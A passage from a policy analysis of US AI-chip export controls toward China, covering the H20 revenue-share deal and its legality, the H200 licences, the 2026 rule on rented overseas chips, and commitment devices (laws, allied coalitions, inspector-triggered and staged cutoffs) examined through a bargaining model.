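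Derek Scissors of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, told Fortune (2025) that risking national security for tax revenue was "effectively the same as cutting the defense budget". The amounts are probably too small for revenue alone to decide the matter. Even $1.1 billion a quarter is less than a thousandth of federal revenue. Nvidia's actual H20 sales under the August licences were $60 million, and 15% of that is $9 million. AMD sold about $390 million of its MI308 chips to China in the last quarter of 2025, according to StorageNewsletter's *AMD*, and 15% of that is about $58 million. Reuters' *Lisa Su Says AMD Ready to Pay 15% Tax on Exports* (2025) reported that Su, AMD's chief executive, had said the company was prepared to pay.

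The arrangement probably did more harm to Washington's threats by giving Beijing reason to think that Washington saw little value in denying it the H20. A government that thought the chip seriously dangerous would hardly permit its sale for 15% of the price. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, complained that the deal made American security principles look "negotiable for the right fee". But the fee cannot be the original reason for the reversal, since the government had promised the licences about four weeks before Trump announced the fee. Wang described the fee as an add-on that gave the government a chance to raise revenue.

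The same incentive helps make a promise of supply believable, because the Treasury would lose its share if Washington stopped the chips after China had accepted inspectors. A larger share would make that promise slightly more believable, but it would also slightly weaken the threat to withhold chips.

### Legal objections to the share

The government's legal authority to collect the money is doubtful. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, under which BIS issues export licences, forbids any fee "in connection with" a licence application. Thea Kendler, a former export-control official, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the authority for the arrangement was "murky" even if the payments were side deals outside the licensing process.

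Dong (2026), in *Trump's Illegal AI Chip Export Controls, and Who Can Challenge Them*, adds two constitutional objections. One is that only Congress can impose taxes. An agency may charge a fee to cover the cost of a service, but a percentage of sales does not depend on the cost of reading an application. Trump said he wanted Huang to "pay us as a country something", which makes the deal sound like a way to raise revenue.

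The other objection rests on the Constitution's Export Clause, which bars any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state. The Washington Examiner's *Trump administration pay-to-play tactics on AI chip sales to China?* cites a 1998 ruling in which the Supreme Court struck down a charge on cargo leaving American ports, even though Congress had approved it and called it a user fee. The government could argue that the clause does not cover the H20, because TSMC makes the chip in Taiwan and Nvidia can ship it to China from there. Some court decisions suggest that the clause protects only goods leaving American soil, but the Supreme Court has not settled the point.

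As of March 2026, no court had interpreted the ban on licence fees, according to CRS. The companies that pay have little reason to sue, since the government could respond to a defeat by refusing the licences. Dong argues that others could sue, including rival chipmakers and American customers whose orders arrive late because of Chinese demand. Two Nvidia shareholders went to court in Delaware in January 2026, but they asked only to see company records.

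Legal uncertainty affected the trade from the start. In August 2025 Kress said officials had expressed an "expectation" of receiving 15% of the revenue from licensed H20 sales but had published no regulation requiring it. According to Fortune (2025), Nvidia also warned investors that such a request might expose it to lawsuits and help competitors that didn't have to pay. Congress could remove the ban on licence fees, but it cannot authorise a tax that violates the Export Clause. If Washington made its licences conditional on the payment and a court then blocked the payment, chip sales might stop too, even if China had kept its side of a bargain and the president wanted to keep his.

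## The H200 licences and the November 2026 rule on rented chips

After the H20 reversal, Beijing had to judge whether Washington would keep giving way over chips. Washington's next two large decisions gave mixed evidence. In December 2025 it agreed to let China buy the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20, but in November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' use of rented chips in other countries.

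### The terms of the H200 sales

On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. He left out the newer Blackwell chips. US rules rate a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations the chip can do each second multiplied by the length, in bits, of the numbers it works on. By that measure an H200 is more than six times as powerful as an H20.

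Until January 2026, officials reviewed applications to export the H200 with a presumption of refusal. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and weaker chips. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, exporters must certify that the United States has enough supply, send the chips to an independent American tester, and check who their customers are and who might use the chips remotely.

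The tests also give Washington a way to collect its 25%. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China now enters the United States for testing and incurs an import tariff. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Washington used the same performance thresholds to raise tariffs on chips when it changed the licensing policy. An import tariff is probably easier to defend in court than the 15% payment on the H20, which looked like a fee for a licence or a tax on exports.

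The supply condition makes it harder for Washington to promise steady deliveries. If American cloud companies run short of H200s, Nvidia can no longer certify that the United States has enough, and sales to China have to stop even if Beijing has done everything Washington asked. Officials could also end the sales quietly by reading the condition more strictly. The White House had opposed the GAIN AI Act, which would have had much the same effect as this condition.

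The H200 decision also helps test the explanations for the H20 reversal. Mineral shortages explain the H200 decision poorly, because Washington and Beijing had settled their rare-earth dispute more than five weeks earlier and China made no obvious concession in return, though Trump may still have wanted to protect the truce. Nvidia's lobbying is a better explanation, since Jensen Huang had been asking to sell stronger chips. The decision also fits the "sliding scale" that Rhodium Group described. Whichever explanation is right, Washington seems to have put a low denial value (D) on the H200. That makes a threat to withhold this chip harder to believe, but it is weak evidence about Blackwell.

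### What China bought

H200s sold better than licensed H20s had in 2025, when Beijing discouraged companies from buying them. Beijing still withheld approval for large imports, though, and Chinese companies bought far fewer chips than Washington had approved. US officials approved the sale of about 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, while Nvidia's licensed Hopper sales in the two quarters to October 2026 came to at most $3.3 billion. At an assumed price of $25,000 a chip, that is about 130,000 chips, or 15% of the number approved. At the same price, the 600,000 H200s that AsiaOne reported in storage in Hong Kong would be worth $15 billion. Either Nvidia had not yet booked most of them as sales, or the reported count was too high.

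A threat to withhold goods is less effective when the target declines them, but it is no less credible. In the original example, a cutoff would cost China 12, and Beijing concedes because it sees an even chance of a cutoff. Suppose Beijing first cuts its purchases by three quarters, and the sender cost (C), D and China's loss (L) all fall in proportion. A cutoff now costs Washington at most 2.25, well below its new limit of 3.75, so Beijing can be certain that Washington would carry out the threat. But the cutoff would cost China only 3, plus a one-in-five chance of conceding later at a cost of 5, for an expected cost of 4. Conceding at once costs 5, so Beijing refuses.

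Beijing has given up chips worth 9 so that it loses 4 instead of 5 from a single threat. It would do so only if it expected many more demands or had other reasons to refuse the chips. For example, it may want to reserve Chinese customers for Huawei, which it might have done even if Washington had made no threats. Refusing H200s also hurt China less than this example suggests, because Chinese companies could rent better chips abroad.

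### The rule on rented chips

In 2009 BIS took the position that providing computing power over a network was not subject to export controls, and it reaffirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. Buying chips abroad was harder because a Chinese company's foreign subsidiaries need a licence for advanced chips, as guidance from May 2026 confirmed, according to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). A subsidiary in Singapore that could not get a licence could still rent the same chips from a Singaporean company.

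BIS's November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, closes much of this gap by controlling which data centres can get chips. A supplier now needs a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, roughly the combined power of 760 H200s or 330 of Nvidia's B200 Blackwell chips. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of chips, so the rule still allows small rentals but restricts large training runs.

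An operator can't avoid the threshold by dividing the chips among networked sites, because BIS adds together the computing power of data centres that share resources over a network, as Morrison Foerster explains. Sites that don't share resources could each stay below the limit, but chips training one large model have to exchange data constantly, so scattered groups of 700 would be much less useful for training than for running finished models. The rule also applies if an operator buys chips for a permitted customer and later rents them to a Chinese one.

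Suppliers also need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company will use them, because BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk that chips sent there will be diverted. Companies with American headquarters are exempt as long as they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). This reduces the sender cost, since Microsoft and Amazon can keep building data centres in Malaysia with Nvidia's chips. The limit on serving Chinese companies does not cover the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies.

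Another part of the rule makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to work with TSMC, as TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports. If this restriction works, China will have fewer substitutes for American chips.

The Institute for Progress had forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027. If the rule stopped half of that, China would have about a sixth less computing power than forecast, unless it found replacements. Chinese companies would then need H200s more, and a threat to withhold them would regain some of the force it lost when Beijing declined to buy. Washington can no longer threaten to restrict rentals because it has already restricted them, but it could offer Beijing licences for rented chips as a reward.

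### How much resolve the rule showed

The rule's timing suggests resolve. BIS filed it on 16 November, in the week Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping in Shenzhen and less than two months before the trade truce was to expire. Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026) reports that US officials were preparing for a possible Chinese response, so they evidently knew they were risking retaliation and went ahead. A government that cared only about the truce would probably have waited until after the summit.

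But Washington was also making concessions to preserve the truce. A week earlier, BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) had prolonged the suspension of the affiliates rule until 10 January 2027. The rule had set off the 2025 rare-earth confrontation.

The administration was divided too. BIS normally drafts chip rules and then asks other agencies for comments, but this time the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule. TechSpot reports that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former State Department official, took this as proof that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that his department and others had pushed for action for months and that Commerce had stood in the way. In 2025 Bessent had defended the reversal of the H20 restriction by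 calling the restriction a negotiating chip, so an official's past position doesn't reliably predict what he will support later.

McGuire may overstate Commerce's resistance. Shortly before the rule came out, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported, citing two people familiar with the process, that the department was finishing it. Commerce may have been working on the rule willingly but slowly, or it may have given in by then. This matters to Beijing because BIS, which is part of Commerce, will decide the licence applications and police the data centres. If Commerce never wanted the rule, BIS could approve applications generously without anyone having to announce a retreat.

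Data centres that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. After that they "face future export restrictions", in the rule's words, as quoted by Morrison Foerster. Before that date, Beijing can learn little about how strictly Washington will treat them.

How much the rule changes Beijing's belief depends on how likely an unresolved government would have been to issue it. On the least favourable reading of the H20 reversal, Beijing saw only a 0.30 chance that Washington was resolved. Suppose a resolved government would issue such a rule just before a summit 60% of the time and an unresolved one 30% of the time. Beijing's belief should then rise to 0.46, above the 0.38 at which it concedes in the original example. But if an unresolved government expected to enforce the rule loosely, it might issue it 50%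 of the time. The belief would then rise only to 0.34, and Beijing would still refuse. Refusing licences to large data centres in February would be stronger evidence of resolve, because a bluffing government would find that harder to imitate.

Even strict enforcement would mainly show that Washington wants to deny China computing power, because the rule came with no demand that China could meet to have it lifted. If the rule leads Beijing to raise its estimate of D from 3 to 4, Beijing should expect Washington to carry out a cutoff that costs Washington as much as 7, rather than 6. But it should also expect Washington to break a promise of supply whenever a cutoff would cost Washington less than 4. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, gave Beijing more reason to doubt such promises when he welcomed the rule and said America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale"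 to China (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026).

In the rule, BIS warned countries other than China that it would consider import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower export-control status if they tolerated evasion. These threats are probably easier to believe than a threat against China. Malaysia, for example, cannot retaliate on China's scale, and during a chip shortage Nvidia could sell chips meant for Malaysian customers to other buyers. But BIS did not say how much evasion would trigger these measures, so it could overlook a breach without clearly breaking its word.

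### China's warning and its decision to wait

China's Commerce Ministry said that the new restrictions violated understandings between the two presidents and warned of countermeasures if Washington proceeded, according to The Straits Times. The Shenzhen summit still went ahead in the same week the chip rule took effect, and the presidents agreed there to set up guardrails for AI. Both governments were evidently willing to discuss AI safety without first settling the dispute over chips.

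Beijing then extended its pause on the minerals ban. Shortly afterwards, a subsidiary of China Southern Airlines agreed to buy 50 Boeing jets. The order was Boeing's biggest from a Chinese airline since 2017 and helped meet a pledge from a summit in May. Both moves followed Huang's return to Nvidia, but The Straits Times found no evidence of a connection.

In this exchange China was the sender, and by late November it had not carried out its threat. The ministry had not named a countermeasure, and it could argue that Washington would not "proceed" until enforcement of the rule began. Snyder and Borghard found that leaders prefer such vague warnings because they are easy to drop. China's inaction therefore gives Washington little reason to conclude that Beijing was bluffing.

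Beijing had several reasons to wait. Zhou Mi, the Commerce Ministry researcher, said Beijing's response would depend on how much the American measures harmed Chinese companies, which nobody could know before Washington started enforcing them. The Communist Party's leadership congress in 2027 also gives Xi a reason to want calm. Dennis Wilder, a former CIA official, told The Straits Times that Trump's support for Huang had reassured the Chinese that the president still believed in selling them technology. On that view, Beijing was hoping Trump would overrule the officials who wrote the rule.

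Zhao Minghao of Fudan University in Shanghai gave a less hopeful account. He thought Beijing was keeping the AI dispute separate from the truce while retaining a "re-escalation switch" in case Washington's next chip measure went further. Both accounts fit Beijing's decision to wait, so we can't infer from it whether Beijing expects Washington to enforce the rule.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Florida. An American investigation into Chinese manufacturing overcapacity may also finish by the end of the year, and could lead to new tariffs.

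| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce expires, along with the US suspension of the affiliates rule and China's pause on its additional rare-earth controls |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments on the rental rule close |
| 17 February 2027 | Data centres already serving Chinese companies need a licence to continue |

Washington and Beijing will therefore have to make their decision on renewing the truce before Washington has to act against existing data centres. Washington could offer lenient licensing in exchange for continued mineral supplies, and BIS could cite the public comments as its reason for softening the rule. Beijing would then have more evidence that the United States imposes chip restrictions on schedule and later trades them away. If Washington renewed the truce and still enforced the rule in February, Beijing would have to take Washington's next threat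 more seriously.

### Nvidia stops shipping

Betz (2026) reported on 18 November, in *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, that Nvidia had stopped shipping Hopper chips to China despite having US licences to do so, and had left Chinese data-centre sales out of its forecast for the next quarter.

The US government could now ban these sales without forcing Nvidia to lower its forecast, so the company would have less to complain about. The H20 restriction forced Nvidia to announce a charge of billions of dollars, a loss that every legislator could understand. If the government banned sales that investors do not expect, Nvidia would have no similar loss to announce, unless it still held a large stock of H200s.

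However, the forecast is a weak guide to what Nvidia would lose. Its previous forecast also assumed no such sales to China, and it then sold $2.4 billion of chips there. Companies often leave doubtful revenue out of a forecast so that they don't disappoint investors later. The sender cost depends on what Nvidia would have earned without a cutoff. If it had a 40% chance of resuming sales at the October level, a cutoff would cost it about $0.7 billion a quarter in expected gross profit before it resold any of the capacity, which is a small sum for Nvidia.

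The halt in H200 shipments weakens a promise of supply more than a threat to withhold it. A licence lets Nvidia sell H200s, but it does not oblige Nvidia to ship them or Beijing to let them in. If Washington offered steady H200 licences in return for limits on AI, it would be offering a chip that Beijing has mostly declined and Nvidia has stopped sending. Beijing would probably concede more for Blackwell chips or access to rented ones, but those are what Washington least wants China to have.

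## Ways to make the threat and the promise of supply binding

Washington wants Beijing to expect a cutoff if it refuses a demand and steady supply if it accepts. In the model, most changes that make Washington more willing to cut off chips after Beijing refuses also make it more willing to cut them off after Beijing complies. A commitment device is an arrangement a government makes in advance to limit its own later choices, and the most useful ones for chips would affect only one of these two decisions.

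### Laws that restrict licences

Congress may soon bind the president by law. Faisal reports that on 3 December 2026 Tim Scott backed a plan to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill, and that he was the last lawmaker whose approval it needed. By mid-October the full House had passed its version of the defence bill, but the Senate's had only cleared committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). As of 4 December, congressional leaders had not released the combined text, which still needs final votes and the president's signature.

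The main bill, the AI Overwatch Act, divides chips into two groups. For chips such as the H200, BIS would have to send each proposed licence to two congressional committees and wait 30 days. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025) would let Congress block the sale during that time by joint resolution, which the president could veto. For more powerful chips, BIS would have to refuse every licence. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) draws the line at a total processing performance of 21,000, compared with roughly 15,800 for an H200 and 36,000 for a B200. Both versions, as introduced, would also cancel existing licences for China.

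The bill has changed on its way through Congress. A House committee approved a version that banned Blackwell sales for at least two years, according to *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia’s China Win* (2026). The version in the Senate's defence bill has an 18-month ban, according to *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), a release from the office of the sponsor, Senator Jim Banks. The release does not mention cancelling existing licences.

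If the ban became law around the end of 2026, it would last until at least the middle of 2028. Until then, Washington could not use Blackwell chips to bargain unless Congress changed the law, because Beijing would be certain not to get them whatever it conceded.

For the H200, the effect would depend on how Congress used its 30 days. The procedure copies one that Congress has used for arms sales since 1976. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, counts about 300 resolutions to block such sales, none of which succeeded. Congress has had more influence through informal holds, in which committee leaders object in private and the State Department delays a sale. Khawam doubts that this custom would carry over to chips while the administration opposes the law.

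The review would make it politically harder to supply chips both before and after China complied, so, like a hostile Congress, it would move the window up without widening it. The Senate text would also require BIS to certify that each sale did not harm America's lead in installed computing power. BIS could hardly certify that for a shipment large enough to persuade Beijing to limit its AI industry.

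A law that makes it hard for a president to back down from a threat also makes it hard to promise relief, because the president needs Congress to change the law. In 1974 Congress denied normal trade terms to communist countries that stopped their citizens from emigrating. American presidents certified from 1994 that Russia complied, but Congress did not repeal the restriction for Russia until 2012, in an act that also imposed new sanctions over human rights. Khawam warns that a chip ban can likewise outlast the reasons for it.

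Congress could instead pass a law binding Washington to both the threat and the promise. The law could order BIS to refuse licences to a country that inspectors found in breach of an agreement, and forbid it to withhold them from a country that inspectors had cleared. Suppose this raised the cost of dropping a threat (A) from 1 to 3 and the cost of breaking a promise (B) from 0 to 2. The window in the original example would widen from 3–6 to 1–8. But legislators who think China should never have advanced chips would vote only for the order to refuse licences, and a later Congress could repeal the ban on withholding them.

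The Chip Security Act, another of the three bills, would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. A House committee approved it in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to Chinese buyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Tracking would raise China's loss from a cutoff (L) by making smuggling harder. It could also make a promise of supply more believable, because Washington gains less from denying chips (a lower D) if it can check that they stay with approved users. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the act, argues that BIS could then approve more exports. But a chip's location doesn't show what the chip is computing. Chinese regulators, who have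 already questioned Nvidia about the H20's security, might also tell companies not to buy tracked chips.

A fourth bill, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the Commerce Department stop Chinese companies from renting Nvidia chips abroad, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). If Congress allows the department to ban these rentals but does not require it to, the president could still offer access in a bargain.

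### Shared rules with other suppliers

If the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined a cutoff, China would lose more (a higher L), and the cutoff would be more likely to win the concession later (a higher p). A would rise too, because a president who dropped the cutoff would embarrass the allies he had persuaded to join.

In *Coercive Cooperation* (1992), Lisa Martin examined 99 cases of sanctions since 1945 to learn when other governments join the leading sender. They cooperated more when the leader accepted substantial costs itself and when an international institution had called for the sanctions. Partners fear that the leader will quit and leave them with the losses. A leader that is already bearing losses is less likely to have imposed sanctions lightly, and if it quits sanctions that an institution called for, it risks losing other members' help on other matters. But leaders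 may accept high costs in the gravest disputes, where partners would have joined anyway, and the statistics can't rule out this explanation.

One of Martin's cases resembles today's chip rules. In June 1982 President Reagan extended a ban on selling equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline to cover foreign companies that used American technology. He had ended the grain embargo the year before, so European governments saw him protecting American farmers while asking European manufacturers to give up contracts. They told their companies to deliver the equipment, and Reagan lifted the ban in November.

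The Dutch could make the same complaint about chips. Faisal reports that the Dutch toolmaker ASML expects about 20% of its revenue this year to come from China. Nvidia's licensed sales there were 2.1% of its revenue last quarter. If Nvidia resold the withheld chips to American companies, the United States might lose almost nothing. That would help convince Beijing that Washington could bear a cutoff, but Martin's evidence suggests it would also make allies harder to recruit.

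The MATCH Act, the third bill in the package, would apply pressure by restricting sales and servicing of machines made by ASML and Tokyo Electron and giving partner governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators have replaced an earlier draft's ban on servicing restricted machines in China with a requirement that companies get American permission. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported China's objections to the three bills in July.

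The damage from one defector depends on what it sells. Nvidia's chips come from TSMC's factories, so Taiwan alone could stop them. Substitutes for them are harder to block. If South Korea sold memory to Huawei, or Japan sold Huawei's suppliers tools that the Dutch had refused to sell, L would fall even if every other government kept to the rules.

China can also try to make a partner defect. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it control of important decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands. China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese plant, carmakers ran short of simple chips, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. Allies would have more reason to hold out if they had agreed beforehand to share minerals and losses.

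A coalition makes the promise of supply harder to keep, because Beijing has to trust every government that can stop the chips. Any joint agreement to cut supply would therefore need a joint commitment to resume it.

### Lower costs for the sender

Washington could lower the sender cost (C) by lining up other buyers before it makes a threat. Compensation mostly moves the loss to taxpayers, as it did during the grain embargo, but a buyer that can use the chips reduces the loss itself. Suppose Nvidia has already made a chip that China would have bought for $25,000. If a national laboratory can get $20,000 worth of use from it, the country loses $5,000 instead of $25,000. This fails if the laboratory lacks the electricity or staff to use the extra chips, or if Nvidia designed them specially for China.

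A permanent guarantee would lower the cost to Washington of stopping supply even after China had complied. Congress could avoid this by allowing the laboratory to buy only after inspectors reported a breach. Suppose a cutoff costs Washington 7 without the guarantee and 5 with it. After a refusal, a cutoff would cost Washington 5, which is below its limit of 6, so it would carry out the threat. After China had complied, a cutoff would still cost 7, more than the 3 Washington would gain from denial.

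Mineral stockpiles are harder to make conditional because they protect American factories from a shortage whatever its cause, even if Washington provoked it by breaking its promise. Congress could require an inspector's finding before the government released minerals, but a president facing closed car plants would press Congress to waive the rule. A reserve also runs down, so it supports a six-month cutoff better than a three-year one.

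### Cutoffs triggered by an inspector's finding

A trigger takes the decision to impose a cutoff away from the president, or makes a cutoff harder for him to avoid. For example, licences might lapse 30 days after inspectors reported a breach unless Congress voted to extend them. In the model this raises A, because the president would have to act publicly to stop the cutoff, whereas without a trigger he could avoid it by not ordering it.

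American law has used such triggers before. A 1994 act required sanctions against countries without recognised nuclear arsenals that tested a nuclear weapon. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions. By July Congress had exempted farm exports, which let American growers sell wheat to Pakistan, and in October it allowed the president to waive most of the other sanctions. The trigger made punishment almost certain, but the two governments wanted the tests more than they feared the sanctions (K was above L). The sanctions were also weakened once American exporters began to lose sales.

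The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran used a different method to stop governments that might protect Iran from blocking sanctions. Any party could report a serious breach to the UN Security Council, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A veto could only block that vote, so it could not stop the sanctions from returning. Britain, France and Germany started the process in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. The process still depended on a political choice, because a government had to decide to report a breach.

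A trigger for withholding chips would work best if it were tied to a breach that is easy to establish. Inspectors know when guards have turned them away from a data centre, but may never be sure whether a company has hidden a training run. They may also report breaches that didn't happen. If they do so in 5% of years, there is about a 40% chance of at least one false report in ten years. If a false report led to a full cutoff with L = 12, China would expect to lose 5 from complying and 4.8 from the risk of a false report, or 9.8 in all. If it defied and a cutoff were certain, it would expect to lose 12, plus 1 for a one-in-five chance of conceding later and losing another 5, or 13 in all. Complying would still be better, but by only 3.2, compared with 8 if inspectors made no mistakes. An appeal process or a small first cut would reduce the risk from false reports.

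### Staged cuts after a refused inspection

A staged cutoff divides C and L into parts. BIS could adapt its January 2026 rule for this, which according to Khawam limits shipments of each chip to China to half of that chip's American sales. Washington could lower the limit in steps.

Suppose China has agreed to admit inspectors in return for chips, then refuses them entry to one data centre. In the schedule below, a full cutoff would cost Washington 5 (C = 5), with D = 3, A = 1 and L = 12. C, D and L shrink in proportion to the cut. The fourth column assumes the cut cannot change Beijing's mind.

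| Time since refusal | Supply cut | Cost to Washington | Highest cost Washington would accept | China's loss if the cut lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | One quarter | 1.25 | 1.75 | 3 |
| 90 days | One half | 2.5 | 2.5 | 6 |
| 180 days | All | 5 | 4 | 12 |

At the upper end of the window, Washington would go through with the first two cuts even if it expected them to achieve nothing. It would impose the full cutoff only if it saw at least a one-in-ten chance of success. At the usual one-in-five chance, it would accept a cost of up to 6, so the whole schedule is believable. Beijing could put up with the first cut, because admitting the inspectors costs it 5. It would give way before the second if it expected that cut to last.

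A government gives up so little by making the first cut that it might do so even if it were bluffing, so Beijing would learn little about whether the last cut would follow. The first cut also gives Chinese companies 150 days' warning of a full cutoff, which they could use to buy chips elsewhere. Rented computing power avoids part of this problem, since an operator can switch off access within a day and restore it just as fast, and customers can't stockpile it. Licences for rented chips would therefore suit a staged scheme better than sales would, if Beijing were willing to depend on them.

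If China opens the data centre after 100 days, the lower end of the window matters. Withholding the chips would then cost Washington 5 and gain it 3, so it restores supply. But the inspectors might find three times as many chips as China had declared, which could alarm Washington enough to raise D to 6. Washington would then prefer to withhold the chips, and the promise would hold only if breaking it cost at least 1 more.

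The agreement could make the promise of supply more binding by placing the withheld chips with a custodian in a third country, who would release them when inspectors certified that China had complied. Washington would then have to break the agreement openly to stop the delivery. The custodian could hold the chips for a few months but not for years, because AI chips lose much of their value when the next generation arrives.

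### Conditional supply in proposed AI agreements

Cullen O'Keefe's essay *Chips for Peace* (2024) proposes a club of countries led by the United States and its allies. Members would regulate their most advanced AI, share its benefits, and use their control of the chip supply to stop non-members from undercutting the rules. Sharing the benefits lowers a new member's cost of accepting limits (K), and exclusion raises L for countries that stay out.

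The promise of supply would be easier to make credible to a country such as Brazil than to China. The United States gains little from keeping chips from Brazil, so Brazil could expect supply to continue if it followed the rules. China would have more reason to doubt the promise, because it would be joining a group led by a country that was still competing with it.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants to prevent the early development of superintelligent AI, published a different plan in November 2025. The United States and China would jointly lead its draft agreement. Countries would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, put any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips under monitoring, and track newly made chips.

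The draft also limits American training, which would change D in a helpful way. If China complied, when the promise of supply matters, D would be low because Washington would gain less from denying chips that neither country would be using to race. If China broke the limits, when the threat matters, D would be high because Washington would fear the system China was trying to build and would gain a great deal from a cutoff. This depends on China also being able to verify American compliance, and on Washington accepting limits that its own companies would resist.

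### Whether Beijing could trust a seller that gains from denial

Beijing could object that none of these devices removes Washington's interest in a weaker China. Washington might take what it wanted and then find a reason to stop supplying chips, and Beijing would have revealed the location and size of its data centres for nothing.

Washington can still value denial and keep its promise to supply chips, as long as it would lose more than it gains by stopping them. The agreement can ensure this by having the two sides exchange inspections and chips in small instalments. In the worked case, Washington's gain from denial, D, had risen to 6, and it would lose 5 from a cutoff. Suppose inspections are worth 10 to Washington over their whole life, half of that is still to come, and China will end them if the chips stop. The value of the remaining inspections, B, is then 5. Breaking the promise would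 now lose Washington 10 in total, which is more than the 6 it would gain, so it would keep supplying.

The Iran nuclear agreement shows a limit of this reply. International inspectors had repeatedly reported that Iran was complying, but President Trump withdrew in May 2018 and restored American sanctions. He thought it was a bad agreement, so the prospect of losing it did little to restrain him. The same could happen with chips if a new president valued inspections at 2 instead of 10. Instalments also work poorly for information, because American officials would still know what the inspectors had already seen.

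China could do more than Iran to punish a broken promise, since it could withhold minerals as well as end inspections. That makes an American promise to China more believable, though a large American stockpile of minerals would weaken this effect. Beijing might therefore insist on keeping its mineral licensing system as part of any deal.

The AI talks of November 2026 settled almost none of this. In Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Trump said they "didn't get into the definition" of the "minimum guardrails", BigGo Finance reported. He said the same day that he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence. Public accounts of the talks mention no inspectors, limit on training or penalty for a breach. Treasury Secretary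 Scott Bessent said afterwards that the H200 remained the best chip China could buy.
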